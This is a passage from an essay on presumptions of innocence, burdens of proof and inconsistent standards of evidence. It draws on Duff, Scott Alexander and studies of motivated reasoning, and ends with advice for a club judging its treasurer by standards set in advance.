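In *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* (2013), the philosopher Antony Duff argues that there are several presumptions of innocence, all based on the trust that citizens owe one another. For instance, English prosecutors may not bring a case without a realistic prospect of conviction, which protects people from having to stand trial on almost no evidence. Duff's presumptions govern people's behaviour rather than their beliefs. Someone who thinks a neighbour is guilty of a crime may end the friendship or stop doing business with him without infringing any presumption, but painting accusations on his house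 or keeping him out of public places would infringe one.

Duff's line is harder to apply to a crowd than to one person. If everyone in a small town stops doing business with a man, he may be worse off than if a park had banned him, even though Duff's presumption permits what each of them did. In *Presumptions Broad and Narrow* (2013), a reply to critics, Duff acknowledges strong arguments for keeping the presumption as a narrow legal rule, and describes the wider presumptions as moral rather than legal. Coleman, in her work on who must uphold the presumption, similarly gives private bodies more limited duties than public authorities because the presumption belongs to criminal justice, but she thinks the media should not undermine it.

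*The presumption of innocence is a civilizational construct*, an opinion article in Canadian Lawyer, separates the presumption from proof beyond reasonable doubt and says that nobody wants to apply the criminal standard outside criminal courts. Bolinger's examples suggest that some people do, since they include Twitter users who demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt before anyone thought badly of the accused. But the distinction is useful. A school can presume that a teacher is innocent and still keep him away from children, on full pay, while it investigates a serious allegation. This does harm an innocent teacher, but much less than a conviction would, so it requires much less proof.

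### Moving the burden of proof

In everyday argument, people often say that whoever makes a claim has to prove it. The rule saves time, because the person making a claim usually has the best access to the evidence for it, and nobody can investigate everything that strangers say. But often both sides are making a claim, as when a treasurer's critics say he is a thief and his friends say he is honest. Each side can insist that the other has proved nothing, and both may be right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "burden-tennis" in 1988.

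Unlike the parties to a lawsuit, club members have no rule for deciding who loses when neither side has proved its case, and the probability is still 30 per cent. They could reasonably ask the treasurer to account for the missing money, because he kept the records. If he failed to do so, that would be some evidence against him, but it might only show that he keeps poor records.

Another misuse is to demand strict proof only of unwelcome claims. Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) gives the example of a cattle thief who tells ranchers that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow he took is not the cow they bought. Yet he expects his banker to recognise him as the same man who deposited his money.

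Alexander also imagines an official who judges research on the minimum wage. Economists find evidence that it helps the economy, with a p-value below 0.05, and the official asks for 0.01. When they meet that standard, he asks for a randomised experiment. When they persuade governments to run one, he worries that other teams may have left contrary results unpublished. Then a study of six restaurants in Ohio finds a non-significant hint that the minimum wage does harm, and he declares the question settled. Each of his earlier objections was reasonable, so his bias shows only when someone compares how he treats the two sides.

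Unequal standards can have reasons other than bias. A claim may need stronger evidence because it is less likely to begin with, or because acting on it wrongly would do more harm. The official could argue that a mistaken increase in the minimum wage is worse than a mistaken refusal. That might justify waiting for better evidence before raising it, but it would not make a non-significant result from six restaurants conclusive. A person who applies different standards should be able to say which difference in probability or harm explains them.

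The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described how people unknowingly apply a lower standard of proof to claims they like. When they like a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?" and a little supporting evidence is enough, but when they dislike it, they ask "Must I believe this?" and almost any flaw in the evidence lets them say no.

In a well-known experiment published in 1979, Charles Lord and two colleagues gave two studies of the death penalty to students who supported or opposed it. One study suggested that the death penalty deters murder, and the other suggested that it does not. The researchers varied which method each study used, so that each method supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others. Students on both sides tended to find the study that agreed with them more convincing.

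In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a fake saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. Students who believed their result was bad took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test than those who believed it was good. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because a healthy young person has grounds to doubt a sudden diagnosis. The participants' judgements in the death penalty experiment are harder to excuse, because a surprising result can be a reason to suspect a mistake but does not make the same method worse.

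Checking only one side's evidence can mislead even someone who checks it honestly. Suppose a reader finds five studies for a claim and five against it, and three in each group have a serious flaw. If the reader examines only the studies whose conclusions they dislike, they will discard three of those and keep all five of the others, whereas examining all ten would leave two on each side.

### Setting the standard in advance

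Choosing a standard before seeing the evidence makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this with hiring decisions in 2005. Participants assessing applicants for police chief tended to treat a qualification as more important if the male applicant had it. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the preference for men disappeared.

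Some scientific journals now offer registered reports, in which they review a study's question and methods and agree to publish it before anyone knows the results. In 2021, Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. The gap may exist partly because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but it is so large that selective analysis and publication probably explain much of it.

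People who have already seen the evidence can still imagine that it had come out the other way. In 1984 Lord and his colleagues repeated their death penalty experiment and told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which made little difference. Other students had to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias.

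None of these experiments involved a group deciding whether to punish one of its members, but the method takes little effort to try. Before opening the bank statements, the club's committee could write down how sure it must be to require a second signature, dismiss the treasurer or accuse him publicly. It should also agree on what different findings would mean, because a member who wants the treasurer gone could keep the 50 per cent threshold and simply raise her estimate to 51 per cent. For example, the committee might decide that unexplained payments to his own account would justify dismissing him, but that a few missing receipts would not.

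If the statements show something nobody planned for, such as payments made with another member's password, the committee should change its rule openly and ask whether it would have made the same change for a treasurer it liked more or less.
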